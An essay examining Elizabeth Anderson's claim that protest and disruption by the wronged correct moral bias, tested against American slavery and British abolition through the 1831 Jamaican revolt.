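# Protest, disruption and moral argument as causes of change in moral norms

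## What Anderson claims about power, protest and moral learning

A moral norm is a rule about how people may treat one another that a society expects its members to follow and enforces on those who do not. Three hundred years ago most Europeans took slavery for granted, and today almost nobody defends it in public. Scholars disagree about what causes such changes in norms. An old answer, popular with philosophers, is that argument causes them. Somebody states a principle and shows that a common practice violates it, and in time people give up the practice. Historians have more often pointed to economic interest, war, religion, or the struggles of the people the old norm harmed.

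Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, is among those who stress struggle, but she takes the unusual view that protest can correct moral mistakes, much as a well-designed experiment can correct a scientist's wishful thinking. Her account of protest belongs as much to social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things together, as to ethics. The University at Buffalo School of Law listed social epistemology among her fields when it announced her lecture *The Protestant Work Ethic and the Roots of Populist Authoritarianism* (2026).

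Anderson makes the claim in three texts. The earliest is "Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress", on Britain's abolition of slavery; the University of Kansas' *The Lindley Lectures* lists it under 2014. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) discusses the American dispute over slavery and the failure of white abolitionists' arguments in it. In *The social epistemology of morality* (2016), a chapter in a collection on how groups form beliefs, she criticizes the French abolitionist Condorcet.

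All three respond to a puzzle that Anderson had already raised in a 2013 talk, also called *The Social Epistemology of Morality*. Most people today think that the world learned something when it turned against slavery. But if their only reason for thinking so is that they now believe slavery is wrong, they are begging the question, and a defender of slavery could have justified his own views in the same way. Anderson's solution, which she restated in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), is to judge how the belief changed before judging the belief itself. If a society changed its rules through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new rules are better. On this account, moral learning is a change in moral belief produced by a process that corrects error.

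She names two such processes, the reduction of bias and the experiment in living, in which people try out a different set of rules and see whether they can live with the results. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, applied this idea to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery, where landowners, officials and freed people fought over what "free labour" would mean. According to Anderson, the freed people ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists, acting on their principles, would have given them.

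### Why power distorts moral judgement

Anderson is a contractualist who thinks that the right rules for living together are the ones that everybody under them could accept. As she explains in the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast interview, this makes moral inquiry partly empirical, because somebody has to find out from people whether they can live under a rule. A philosopher can imagine how people would respond to a rule without asking them, but Anderson calls this simulated deliberation and trusts it less than real deliberation. Even real deliberation often fails, since people think hard about a big decision, make it, and then regret it.

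Anderson, following the American pragmatist John Dewey, holds that people who can enforce their demands without answering to anyone find it extraordinarily hard to tell what they want from what is right. The philosopher Agnes Tam reconstructs this view before criticising it. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, she explains the moral bias of the powerful as a tendency, when a moral belief conflicts with a selfish desire, to bend the facts or the principle until the obligation weighs less or no longer applies, often without noticing.

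The same applies to groups. A group that can impose its moral views on another never has to test them against the other group's replies. It also has the most say over which rules society enforces, so those rules will tend to favor it. People with no real choice comply with the rules, and the powerful group can easily mistake their compliance for consent.

Anderson compares moral inquiry to medicine, where researchers run double-blind, placebo-controlled trials because honest people tend to see the results they hope for. Her argument therefore does not imply that the powerful are more wicked than other people. She wants similar safeguards for moral inquiry. She claims that, as with medical trials, conclusions reached this way deserve more confidence, though any one of them may still be false.

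### Condorcet on women and slaves

Anderson's best example is the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and philosopher of the French Enlightenment, who published an attack on slavery in 1781 and later argued that women should have the vote. He argued that the law was violating women's rights and so should recognise them at once. He also thought that slavery grievously violated the rights of slaves, yet he proposed a gradual emancipation under which most people born into slavery in his day would have stayed in it for decades.

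Accounts of his reasons differ. The narrator of the Prindle Institute interview says he worried that the economy would collapse and that slaveholders would lose their fortunes. In Tam's version, he did not rest his case on economics, although he foresaw the ruin of the plantations among other disasters. He imagined that if France freed all the slaves at once, they would form mobs and take revenge, and civilisation in the colonies would break down. He also imagined that the masters, with their record of rape, robbery and murder, could meanwhile teach the slaves to use freedom responsibly.

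Anderson infers a bias from the mismatch between the two proposals. The inference is good, but the mismatch alone is not enough to support it. Condorcet could have said that he expected different consequences in the two cases, and a reformer who expects bloodshed has a reason to go slowly. A legislator might also accept delay to get a deal. Anderson herself points out that most Latin American countries chose gradual emancipation because it was a way to get the owners to cooperate. The stronger evidence of bias is in what Condorcet expected, because he saw the victims as the danger and the perpetrators as their teachers, though none of his principles required him to.

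Privilege alone cannot explain the difference between Condorcet's positions on women and on slaves. As a man in the France of his time, he also had power over women, yet he demanded immediate equality for them. Anderson's explanation, as Tam reports it, also cites his isolation from the slaves in the colonies. He was not isolated from women, and his wife, Sophie de Grouchy, was a philosopher who could challenge his views in person. If isolation explains much of the difference, then ordinary contact, without conflict, may help correct such moral errors.

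### Contention and the demand made in one's own name

Anderson's remedy is contention, her word for all the ways people contest a rule imposed on them. In the Prindle Institute interview, she describes people complaining about the rule, making claims to change it, and interfering with its ordinary operation. In her 2013 talk, the forms of contention range from argument and litigation to protest and revolution. People also contest a rule when they run away, or when slaves break their tools.

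Anderson contrasts argument alone with argument backed by action. She does not set force against reason, since argument is on the list. Disruption is a form of contention that stops the ordinary working of the rule or institution that people are contesting. Blocking a street is an example, whereas a petition is a form of contention that disrupts little.

A second idea is claim-making, which means demanding a change in one's own name from those who owe it, rather than having somebody else plead one's case. The philosopher Stephen Darwall worked out the underlying distinction in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) with an example. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You might get him to see that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it. He would then have the same sort of reason to move as he has to relieve pain anywhere. Or you might tell him to get off. You then speak as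 somebody with the authority to make that demand and to hold him to account if he ignores it, and the reason you give him exists only because you have that authority. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal.

The distinction mattered in the movement against slavery. In Tam's summary of Anderson's history, white abolitionists tended to think slavery was wrong because of its cruelty and deprivation, and concluded that white people owed the slaves sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding full legal and political rights, which nobody grants out of pity. A well-meaning spokesman can get the content of a claim wrong, and he cannot show that the people he represents are able to speak for themselves by speaking for them.

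But a demand only works on someone who recognises the authority behind it, and this is exactly what a master denies to a slave. He can hear the demand as insolence. Part of the work of a protest movement is therefore to establish standing, and here Anderson draws on Charles Tilly, the historical sociologist who traced the social movement as a form of politics back to the late eighteenth century. Tilly noticed that movements everywhere put on the same four displays:

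- worthiness, for which people turn up sober and neatly dressed, with clergy or mothers with children among them;
- unity, which they show with badges, banners and songs;
- numbers, which opponents can count in signatures or in full streets;
- commitment, which is plain when people march in foul weather or keep coming back after the police have beaten them.

Tilly saw these displays as a way to gain political weight, while Anderson treats them as a source of moral knowledge. In the Prindle Institute interview, she says that one or two people disliking slavery shows very little, but that hundreds of thousands organising against it is strong evidence that slavery is not a rule everyone could accept. By showing worthiness and commitment, protesters also counter powerful people's suspicion that they are unfit for what they ask. However, the displays are evidence of what the marchers will not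 tolerate, and only indirectly of whether they are right. The white Southerners who overthrew Reconstruction, the attempt to secure Black citizenship after the American Civil War, also had numbers and commitment, for example.

### The argument in steps

Anderson does not number her premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Good moral rules are rules that the people living under them could all accept.
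2. People who can enforce their wishes without answering to anyone tend to mistake what they want for what is right.
3. These people have the largest say over which rules a society enforces, so the rules lean their way.
4. Argument alone seldom removes the bias, because a biased listener can agree to a principle and then apply it to facts that he has bent.
5. The people at the bottom know what the rule does to them, and by acting they can show abilities that the powerful deny they have.
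6. As long as the powerful can carry on as usual, they can wall themselves off from that knowledge.
7. Disruption from below stops them from carrying on as usual, and then they have to respond.
8. So a society that wants to correct the bias in its rules needs contention in which the people the rules wrong take part themselves.

Anderson concludes in her 2015 address that the powerful "won't really listen to reason", by which she means claims from below, "until they no longer have the power to routinely enforce their desires".

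Anderson's claim that argument alone seldom works is historical, and her main evidence is the American debate over slavery. The step in her account most open to objection is the one from disruption to listening. People who can no longer carry on as usual must respond somehow, but they may call the police or find a new rationalisation. Anderson needs disruption to make people listen, and the protesters' claims and conduct to persuade them once they do. If the powerful make concessions only to end the disruption, her premises give no reason to think that they have learned anything.

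Anderson's conclusion has a strong and a weak reading, and much of the disagreement about her comes from switching between the two. The strong reading is that disruption is necessary, because no privileged group gives up a moral error that serves it until somebody takes away its power to enforce the error routinely. The words "won't" and "until" support this reading, as does her remark in the interview that only action on the ground really forces change. The weak reading is that argument alone is unreliable and that disruption by those affected makes correction more likely. The comparison with medical trials fits the weak reading better, because doctors did sometimes find the right drug before anyone had invented the placebo. Anderson's later work also fits it better. In *Can We Talk?*, Anderson (2022) looked for ways to raise moral concerns with people who resist blame and shame, so that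 they might come to share those concerns, and she would have had little reason to do so if she thought that talk never worked. That article concerns fellow citizens in a democracy, though, so one could still defend the strong reading by limiting it to unaccountable power of the kind that masters had over slaves.

The strong and weak readings need different evidence. A single clear case of a dominant group giving up a profitable error in response to argument alone would refute the strong reading. Laws against cruelty to animals and against child labour already cast doubt on it, since neither animals nor small children organised to get them. Condorcet's feminism is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because Anderson's claim is about whole groups and Condorcet was one man. The weak reading is compatible with any number of exceptions, but it is a claim about frequency, so supporting it would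 require knowing how often argument worked alone as well as how often it failed. Anderson's case studies, which come mostly from the end of slavery, show that the mechanism can operate but are little evidence of how common it is.

### What disruption does to the people it disrupts

Anderson writes as if disruption had one effect. It can have three, and they may come apart.

Disruption can supply information. When people run away from a plantation, they refute the claim that they are content there, whether or not the owner loses money. Disruption can also compel attention from people who already have the facts. The owner may have had them in front of him for years. In a Prindle Institute interview, Anderson says Southern officials did too during the civil rights era, and that they would happily set aside a table and let people talk for ever. Interrupting business makes such people look at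 what they had been free to overlook. Finally, disruption can give people a selfish reason to change. Once the old rule hurts their interests enough, purely selfish people will drop it without having looked at the facts.

Information and attention can lead to moral learning. The burden that protest imposes can do so indirectly, by removing the interest that sustained a bias, but it most directly produces a concession, which is a change in conduct or law made to end the burden, whether or not anyone's moral beliefs have changed. In an example Tam takes from Anderson's own material, slaves in the French Caribbean and the American South ran away, broke tools and defended themselves, and the authorities responded by granting them certain rights, including free Saturday afternoons and the right to lodge formal complaints about abuse. Anderson thinks the unrest made officials see how badly the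 masters were behaving. It may have, but frightened officials who had seen nothing new would also have had good reason to grant these rights.

"The norm changed" can therefore mean that people behave differently, that the law is different, or that people believe something different, and none of these guarantees the others. Foot-binding, for example, went on in imperial China for about a thousand years. Tam, relying on the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, notes that many parents bound their daughters' feet even though they knew it was cruel and the practice was illegal.

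Anderson sees this difficulty and grants in the Lindley Lecture that persuading most individuals "is not enough to change habits of conduct underwritten by shared expectations". A person can privately dissent from a rule and still keep it because everyone expects everyone else to. Tam objects that Anderson then treats such conformity as another form of self-serving bias, when it may have little to do with self-interest and may respond to a different approach, such as an appeal to what the group takes pride in. Anderson could reply that a boycott or a march also breaks shared expectations, by letting private dissenters see how many of them there are. That reply seems right, but it describes a movement among members of the dominant group, and Anderson's argument was about claims made by the people that group dominates.

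### Leverage

Whether disruption harms the powerful depends on what they need from the protesters. Anderson has no separate theory of this, but two writers on protest do. Both start from the idea that rulers and employers depend on other people's cooperation.

The political scientist Gene Sharp built his three-volume *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) on that thought. He argued that a ruler has power only because soldiers, clerks, engineers and taxpayers obey him, and that even his ability to punish disobedience depends on the obedience of those who carry out the punishment. People can therefore weaken him by withdrawing their cooperation, whether work, purchases, taxes, service or obedience. One of Sharp's examples is the Kapp Putsch. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The trade unions called a general strike and civil servants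 refused to carry out his orders. Although Kapp had troops in the capital throughout, he gave up and fled within five days.

Sharp also distinguished several ways in which nonviolent struggle succeeds, and they correspond well to the difference between learning and conceding. In conversion, the opponent comes to agree with the protesters. In accommodation, he keeps his opinions but settles because he thinks it better than continuing the fight. In nonviolent coercion, the decision is no longer his because nobody carries out his orders. Sharp thought conversion was rare. A follower of Anderson can accept that and still hope that the children of those who settled will believe what their parents only tolerated, but that further claim would need its own evidence.

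The American sociologist Frances Fox Piven extended the same idea from rulers to all of social life. In *Can Power from Below Change the World?* (2008) she contrasted "interdependent power" with the usual view that power comes from having things such as money, weapons or office. Landlords depend on tenants and factory owners on workers, and vice versa, so people with few resources can still exert power by refusing to cooperate. They mostly do not use this power, which requires them to notice that others rely on them, break rules that make their cooperation seem natural, act together, and hold out while their own wages or homes are at risk. Meanwhile, their opponents can look for people to replace them.

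Leverage is the power a group has because others depend on its cooperation. A group has more leverage when the other side would miss its cooperation more and find it harder to replace. The only crane driver in a port has a great deal of leverage, while a field picker has hardly any if many others are waiting for the job. People are dispensable, in this sense, when the powerful can easily do without their cooperation or replace it. The term describes this lack of dependence and implies nothing about people's worth.

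The planters as a class could never do without slaves, however cruelly they treated them, because the crop depended on slave labour. This affects how far Anderson's argument applies to people whom the powerful can do without. Such people can still supply information by saying and showing what a rule does to them, but they have no way to stop the powerful from carrying on as usual. Piven had described this problem thirty years earlier in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), written with Richard Cloward, a study of protest by unemployed people, industrial workers, Black Southerners and welfare recipients in the United States. Some of the poor, they observed, have so small a part in the institutions around them that they have no cooperation to withhold except keeping the peace. They can riot, but whether anyone then listens depends largely on how much the disorder bothers the authorities.

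## American slavery: arguments that stalled and people who left the plantations

In 1860 slaveholders in the United States held nearly four million people. These people were valued at more than three billion dollars, and the crops they grew made up well over half of the country's exports. *The Mass Politics of Antislavery*, by the historian Matt Karp, gives these figures and calls the country the largest and richest slave society of the modern world. If self-interest distorts moral judgement, it should have done so here, and the slaveholders left many books and sermons in which to look for evidence of it.

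Anderson's 2015 address examines methods that white abolitionists used against the defenders of slavery and that moral philosophers still use. The abolitionists appealed to general principles, chiefly the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God, and asked masters to imagine themselves as slaves. Anderson also considers reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's later name for adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about particular cases until they fit together. She concludes that none of these methods did much to correct the defenders of slavery.

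### The arguments and the replies

The Golden Rule seems to condemn slavery, since no master would want to be a slave. The Presbyterian minister James Henley Thornwell disputed this in *The Rights and the Duties of Masters*, a sermon he preached in Charleston in May 1850 at the dedication of a church for slaves. He argued that the rule cannot oblige us to give people whatever we would want in their place. If it did, no judge could condemn a criminal, and every rich man would have to raise his poor neighbours to his own level. Thornwell took the rule to require only what it would be "right and reasonable" to expect. He concluded that a master should treat his slaves as he would have a right to be treated if he were a slave.

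Immanuel Kant had made the same point about the judge and the criminal in 1785, and the logic is sound. But it means the rule cannot settle the dispute over slavery, which was about what a slave has a right to. An abolitionist who answered "his freedom" was assuming his conclusion, and so was Thornwell when he answered food, shelter, just treatment and the Gospel.

Thornwell conceded even more on equality before God. He rejected the claim of some defenders of slavery that the races had separate origins, and he did not use the claim of others that Africans lived under a biblical curse. He told the congregation that Black people were "of one blood with ourselves" and had an equal share in redemption. But he argued that people's rights depend on their duties, which vary with their place in society. He said a citizen's rights could not belong to people simply as human beings, because then women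 and children would have them too. This was a shrewd example in 1850, when few of his critics wanted women to vote. Critics could not rebut his argument by repeating that all souls are equal, because he already agreed.

Thornwell was less careful about facts. He insisted that a master had a right only to the slave's labour, not to the man himself, and he misdescribed slavery to fit this principle. Opderbeck, in *James Henley Thornwell on "The Rights and Duties of Masters"*, compares his claim with the law of South Carolina, which classed slaves as "chattels personal", meaning movable property. Thornwell dismissed such wording as technical language. He also admitted that the law denied slaves the right to acquire knowledge, but added that masters allowed it in practice.

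The appeal to imagination failed for a related reason. Thornwell agreed that a free Englishman or American "could not endure the condition of African bondage", but he thought Africans were different and that living under a master was the best moral training for them. On that view, a white reader's horror at the thought of being a slave was no evidence of what slavery was like for Africans.

George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, wrote in *Sociology for the South* (1854) that nature makes master and slave friends, and makes employers and free labourers enemies. Three years later, in *Cannibals All*, he called Southern slaves "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world". He claimed that they had food and care in childhood and old age, while Northern capitalists got more work out of their labourers for less money. Anyone who believes this may picture himself as a slave without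 horror, and even think he would be lucky. How people react to imagining themselves as slaves depends on what they already believe about slaves' lives, and masters got their beliefs largely from one another.

Reflective equilibrium has the same weakness on a larger scale. Many white abolitionists, like their opponents, treated the Bible as an authority, accepted that some people properly live under the command of others, and often doubted the abilities of Black people. Thornwell could point out that the apostle Paul told slaves to obey and masters to be just, and that children, apprentices and convicts already worked under orders without having agreed to a contract. He even granted that the original enslavement was a crime, but argued that a wrongful act can create real duties, just as a man who fathers a child wickedly still has to care for it. He combined these claims into a fairly consistent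 position that accepted slavery.

He did shift his position a little for the sake of consistency. He told the legislature's constituents that the state had a duty to protect slaves' rights by law, because those rights were not safe enough without penalties for violating them. This would have made slavery milder, and he proposed it partly to make the masters more secure.

In one of Anderson's own examples, argument changed a slaveholder's mind. William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder and Baptist minister, read the moral philosopher Francis Wayland in order to refute him, came to agree with him, and became an abolitionist. But Anderson notes that Brisbane defined slavery as involuntary servitude in which the servant has no redress against being wronged, and held that the Bible permitted lifelong bondage under a voluntary contract. A country could abolish slavery by that definition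 and still leave people bound to a master for life. Neither Wayland nor Brisbane had learned from the slaves what they would count as freedom.

### Walker and Douglass

David Walker, a free Black man who sold used clothes in Boston, published his *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World* in 1829. Thomas Jefferson had suggested in print that Black people were inferior in reason, and white friends of the slaves had replied to him. Walker said their replies were not enough, because "they are whites—we are blacks", and Black people had to refute the charge themselves, as he did by writing the pamphlet. He quoted the Declaration of Independence back at the Americans who celebrated it, and he attacked colonisation, a plan to send free Black people to Africa that many white reformers then thought humane. He wrote that America belonged more to Black people than to whites, because Black people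 had enriched it with their blood and tears.

When copies of Walker's pamphlet turned up in Southern ports, slaveholders took notice, but Georgia and other states responded by passing laws against circulating such writings. Walker and other free Black people had more success with allies. William Lloyd Garrison, later the best-known white abolitionist, still spoke in favour of colonisation in 1829. Black acquaintances argued him out of it, and in 1832 he published a book against the plan that reprinted the resolutions of Black meetings. This is a good example of moral learning from people who made claims on their own behalf. Garrison changed his mind without anyone disrupting his business, though he also had less to lose than a plantation owner.

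Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838. In his second autobiography, he recalled that the white friends who organised his early lectures wanted him to tell his story and leave the reasoning to them. "Give us the facts", one said, "we will take care of the philosophy." Douglass found he could not just narrate wrongs when he felt like denouncing them.

In his 1852 speech on the Fourth of July, Douglass explained why the debate had stalled. He refused to argue that the slave is a man, because slaveholders had already conceded it. Virginia, he said, punished seventy-two crimes with death when a Black man committed them, and only two when a white man did. Such laws treated slaves as responsible moral agents, which no one does with cattle. Thornwell had used the same premise to defend slavery. Douglass also saw no need to prove that slavery was wrong, since every man knew it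 was wrong for himself. He concluded that the country needed "scorching irony, not convincing argument".

Douglass also rejected the pity that many white abolitionists offered. Early in 1865, with emancipation nearly won, he told a white audience in Boston that he asked for "not benevolence, not pity, not sympathy, but simply justice". By justice he meant the vote, whereas people moved only by pity would have settled for much less.

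### What a fugitive proves

Slaves had good reason not to tell their masters what they thought. Douglass, in his *Narrative* (1845), describes a man who met his owner on the road without recognising him. When the owner asked how his master treated him, the man said badly. Some weeks later he was in chains on his way to a Georgia trader. People on the plantation learned to say they were content. Douglass also met Northerners who took slaves' singing as proof of happiness, but in his experience slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

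This is why Anderson gives so much weight to what slaves did. In the Prindle Institute interview, she answers Fitzhugh's comparison by pointing out that slaves escaped to the North in a continuous stream, while no stream of free workers went South asking for masters. If slaves lived better than wage workers, one would expect some movement the other way. Northern workers could also say for themselves that they did not want an owner, and she thinks it was important that they did.

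The inference is stronger than it first looks, because patrols, dogs and the law stood in the way of a slave going north, while a labourer in Ohio could have offered himself to a planter whenever he liked. *Runaway Slaves* (1999), by John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger, estimates that more than 50,000 slaves ran off each year, mostly for days or weeks. A defender of slavery might point out that the 1850 census recorded only about a thousand fugitives for the year. But that figure doesn't show how many tried, and people with children or parents on the plantation had reasons to stay even if they were not content.

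A small number of free Black people even asked to be enslaved. In the 1850s Virginia let them choose a master, and the historian Ted Maris-Wolf found more than a hundred who applied. He argues that most of them did it to stay near their families, because another Virginia law required freed people to leave the state. Their applications therefore don't support Fitzhugh's defense of slavery.

Everyday acts of refusal are harder to interpret. Anderson mentions slaves who left without a pass, broke tools, or killed and roasted one of the owner's pigs, and she treats these acts as declarations that they did not accept the regime. But someone could also break a tool by accident or steal a pig out of hunger. Testimony from the people concerned helps. In *From Sundown to Sunup*, Rawick drew on interviews conducted with former slaves in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that they had been well aware of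 their situation and had built a social life of their own.

Masters had other explanations for escape and resistance. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Southern physician, claimed that slaves who ran away suffered from a disease he called drapetomania, and he invented a second disease for those who broke things. Thornwell blamed outsiders for turning servants against their masters. In the same sermon, apparently without seeing any conflict, he described slaves who greeted a white child's birth "with smiles of joy", a city that had learned to watch every gathering of Black people, and the new church as a fortress against rebellion.

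Thornwell's defense of slavery also did not depend on slaves being happy. He based it on duty, and he could regard a fugitive as a man neglecting his duty. The flow of fugitives refuted Fitzhugh's claim that slaves were happy but did not refute Thornwell's theology, so it mattered most to people who were still undecided.

After 1850, federal law required Northerners to help catch runaways. In 1854 abolitionists in Boston tried to free a captured fugitive named Anthony Burns. An essay published by Liberty Fund presents the attempt as Frederick Douglass's philosophy of resistance in action. They failed, and troops marched Burns through enormous crowds to a ship. Amos Lawrence, a conservative businessman, wrote that he and his friends had gone to bed as compromisers and "waked up stark mad Abolitionists". Lawrence had known about slavery for years, but Burns's escape and the federal effort to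 return him brought it to his own city.

### The general strike

The Civil War made flight far easier. In May 1861 three slaves whom the Confederates had put to work on a gun battery rowed across to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. The commander, a lawyer named Benjamin Butler, refused to return them, arguing that an army may keep property the enemy is using against it. Within months hundreds more had come, and Congress passed a law that backed him. Butler's reasoning still treated the men as property, but they had seen that each side needed their labour and that they could take it from one to the other.

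W. E. B. Du Bois, in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), called this movement a general strike against the conditions of plantation work, one that eventually involved "perhaps a half million people" directly. Later research supports his estimate. Historians at the Freedmen and Southern Society Project, who edited the federal records of emancipation, counted at least 474,000 Black people in some form of Union-sponsored labour by the end of the war. That is about one in eight of the people enslaved in 1860, although the count includes some who were already free.

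Du Bois's word "strike" is more disputed. Strikers usually act together, make demands of an employer and intend to return to work when he meets them. Most of the people who left the plantations had no central organisation and no wish to return, and they tended to leave when Union troops came within reach. For this reason, James McPherson has argued that talk of slaves freeing themselves gives them credit for what Lincoln and the army did. Steven Hahn thinks historians have understated what the slaves did, and he asks whether they overlooked the greatest slave rebellion in modern history. David Roediger defends Du Bois's term.

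McPherson is right that few slaves could have escaped without the Union army nearby. But the army did not make them come, and at first many officers sent them back. Calling their departure a "strike" rather than a "flight" also accounts for the harm it did to the slaveholders they left. The Confederacy relied on slaves for food and fortifications while white men fought. In October 1862 it exempted one white man from conscription on any plantation with twenty or more slaves, so that he could control them. The exemption was a serious loss to an outnumbered army, and poorer soldiers resented it. Slaves had gained leverage because they had become harder to replace just as it became easier for them to leave.

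The Union came to need them too. About 179,000 Black men served in its army and some 19,000 in its navy, most of them former slaves. They kept making claims once in uniform. The government paid Black soldiers less than white ones, and two Massachusetts regiments refused any pay for over a year while continuing to fight. Corporal James Henry Gooding wrote to Lincoln to ask whether they were soldiers or labourers. Congress granted equal pay in June 1864.

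Anderson says that military service showed whites a competence and dignity that they had denied. The best evidence for her logic is an objection that Confederate General Howell Cobb made in January 1865, when his own side was considering Black troops: "If slaves will make good soldiers our whole theory of slavery is wrong." Cobb recognized what would refute his theory, but he still said that slaves would not make good soldiers, disregarding the tens of thousands who had by then been fighting against the Confederacy for two years.

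### One country, Northern opinion and the war

Even if all this is right, a critic could object that Anderson builds a general theory on one country's history. She has also looked at Haiti, Jamaica and Britain, but those cases all concern slavery, and they are not independent, since abolitionists and planters in each country watched the others closely. Resistance also cannot by itself explain why slavery ended when it did. Slaves resisted everywhere for centuries, and Karp notes that even collective rebellion seldom threatened a slave regime before the revolutions of the late eighteenth century.

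A comparison within the United States supports her view better. Between 1777 and 1804 the Northern states ended slavery or set a date for its end, mostly without any mass disruption by slaves. In Massachusetts, Elizabeth Freeman sued for her freedom in 1781, citing the new state constitution's declaration that all men are born free and equal, and a jury agreed with her. Slavery mattered little to the economy there. The same principle failed to end slavery for another eighty years where planters' fortunes depended on it. This is what we would expect if self-interest makes people unresponsive to argument. It also means that argument and a lawsuit can be enough when the interest is small.

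The political scientist Neta Crawford's *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) makes the fullest case that argument matters. Its main subject is the end of colonial rule, and it treats the end of slavery and forced labour as an earlier part of the same history. In her account, arguments can change a norm without converting everyone who hears them. Critics first make a practice that people took for granted look as if it needs defending. If the defence fails to convince enough people, the practice loses legitimacy, people come to see their interests and identity differently, and reformers can then write the new belief into law.

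Thornwell's sermon seems to describe the early part of this process. He complained that public opinion across the civilised world had condemned the slave states, and said that this had led Southerners to look harder at the origin of rights and come away "feeling justified". In the South, then, abolitionist argument mainly produced better defences of slavery.

The moral argument against slavery went further in the North, where the Republican Party, founded in 1854 to stop slavery from spreading, won the presidency six years later. Karp stresses that slaveholders were a tiny minority in an electoral democracy, about 350,000 people by one senator's count, and that Northern voters could outnumber them. He says Republicans succeeded by tying the moral case to those voters' material concerns. Most were farmers or lived among them, and many wanted western land without slave plantations on it. They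 did not have to believe in racial equality to vote Republican. On the day New York's voters chose Lincoln in 1860, they also voted heavily against letting Black men vote on the same terms as white men.

Anderson can fairly answer that Northern voters did not hold the power over slaves that was at stake, and that fugitives such as Douglass and Burns had supplied much of what moved them. Crawford's case should still change her account, because abolitionists argued mainly to these Northerners, who listened without first losing any power of their own. As a third party, they had the votes, and later the military force, to overrule the slaveholders.

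The objection from war is more serious, because Anderson judges a change in norms by its process, and war is a poor way to find out who is right. A Confederate victory would not have vindicated slavery. Lincoln justified the Emancipation Proclamation as a "necessary war measure".

The order of events gives her part of a reply. Karp observes that in most other slave societies, antislavery measures followed war or revolution. In the United States, an antislavery party won an election first, and the slaveholders left the Union because of it, as the Confederate president Jefferson Davis explained in April 1861. So a change of mind among Northern voters helped cause the war. During the war, the people who left the plantations pushed the government towards emancipation, which had not been its original aim.

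None of this shows that the slaveholders learned anything, and there is good evidence that many did not. In 1867, two years after the surrender, the Virginia theologian Robert Lewis Dabney published a book defending slavery from Scripture, and within a decade white Southerners had overthrown Reconstruction by violence. Northern opinion is more promising evidence for Anderson's view. In his last public speech, Lincoln said he would prefer that the vote go to Black men who were "very intelligent" and to those who had served as soldiers. Most Northern states that held referendums on Black suffrage in the next three years still rejected it, but Iowa and Minnesota, which had both voted it down before, approved it in 1868. The war was over by then, and their voters had no slaves to lose.

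## Britain and its slave colonies, 1787 to 1838

Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire. The law applied to some 800,000 people, most of them in Caribbean colonies that few British voters had ever seen. This distance means the case does not fit easily with Anderson's argument that the powerful correct their moral errors when the people they wrong confront them. Most of those who petitioned, boycotted sugar and voted against slavery in Britain were neither slaves nor slaveholders.

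### The campaign against the slave trade

Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, European traders shipped around twelve million Africans across the Atlantic, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, and 10 to 15 per cent of them died on the voyage. By the 1780s British ships carried more captives than those of any other nation. In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in a London printing shop and founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. They chose to oppose the trade before slavery itself because Parliament clearly had the power to regulate shipping. They also hoped that planters who could no longer buy new captives would have to take better care of the people they already held.

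Thomas Clarkson, one of the twelve, rode from port to port interviewing sailors and buying shackles and thumbscrews to show audiences. William Wilberforce argued against the slave trade in the House of Commons. In the winter of 1787–88 more than 10,000 people in Manchester, a town of perhaps 50,000, signed a petition against the trade, although the town's merchants sold cotton goods to slave traders. The historian Seymour Drescher counts about a hundred such petitions from around the country in 1788 and 519 in 1792. The 1792 petitions had close to 400,000 signatures.

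The Commons rejected Wilberforce's first motion for abolition in April 1791, and campaigners responded with a boycott of West Indian sugar. William Fox calculated in a popular pamphlet that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one African from slavery or death by going without it for twenty-one months. Clarkson, after touring the country, estimated that 300,000 people had given up sugar. Nobody can check his figure, and sugar had also become more expensive, because the slaves of the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in August 1791 and burned much of the world's largest sugar crop. The boycott withdrew cooperation that the planters needed, since they had to sell their sugar, but the people withdrawing it were British households, where women often made the decision.

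In 1792 the Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually. The Lords put the matter off, war with France broke out the next year, and mass petitioning began to look like sympathy with the French Revolution. The campaign stayed quiet for about a decade. In 1806 the abolitionists got a bill through by presenting it as a war measure against enemy colonies, though it also stopped much of Britain's own slave trade. Parliament banned the rest in 1807, after the Commons voted 283 to 16 in favour.

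### The Jamaican revolt and the Emancipation Act

The ban left slavery in place, and most leading abolitionists wanted to end it slowly. Scanlan's *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* quotes Wilberforce telling Parliament in 1805 that it would be "madness" to free the slaves before they were fit for freedom. From 1823 the government pressed the colonies to treat slaves more mildly, and the colonial assemblies mostly resisted.

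On Christmas Day 1831 tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica stopped work. Their leader, Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had planned for them to refuse to return to work after the holiday until the owners agreed to pay wages. The cane harvest was about to begin, and cut cane spoils within days, so the planters needed their workers badly. Many of the strikers believed that the King had already freed them and that the planters were hiding the news. On 27 December some strikers set fire to estates in the west of the island, and the authorities put down the revolt after about a week of fighting.

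Michael Craton, in *Testing the Chains* (1982), a history of slave resistance in the British Caribbean, estimated that up to 60,000 slaves took part in the Jamaican rebellion, about a fifth of those on the island, and that fourteen white people died. The authorities executed several hundred slaves under martial law. Scanlan also reports a guess by Henry Bleby, a missionary who was in Jamaica at the time, that militiamen murdered as many as 2,000 more. A white mob in Jamaica had tarred Bleby, and he gave the figure in an 1858 speech to American abolitionists, so it is weak evidence for the number, though better evidence that killings went on outside the courts.

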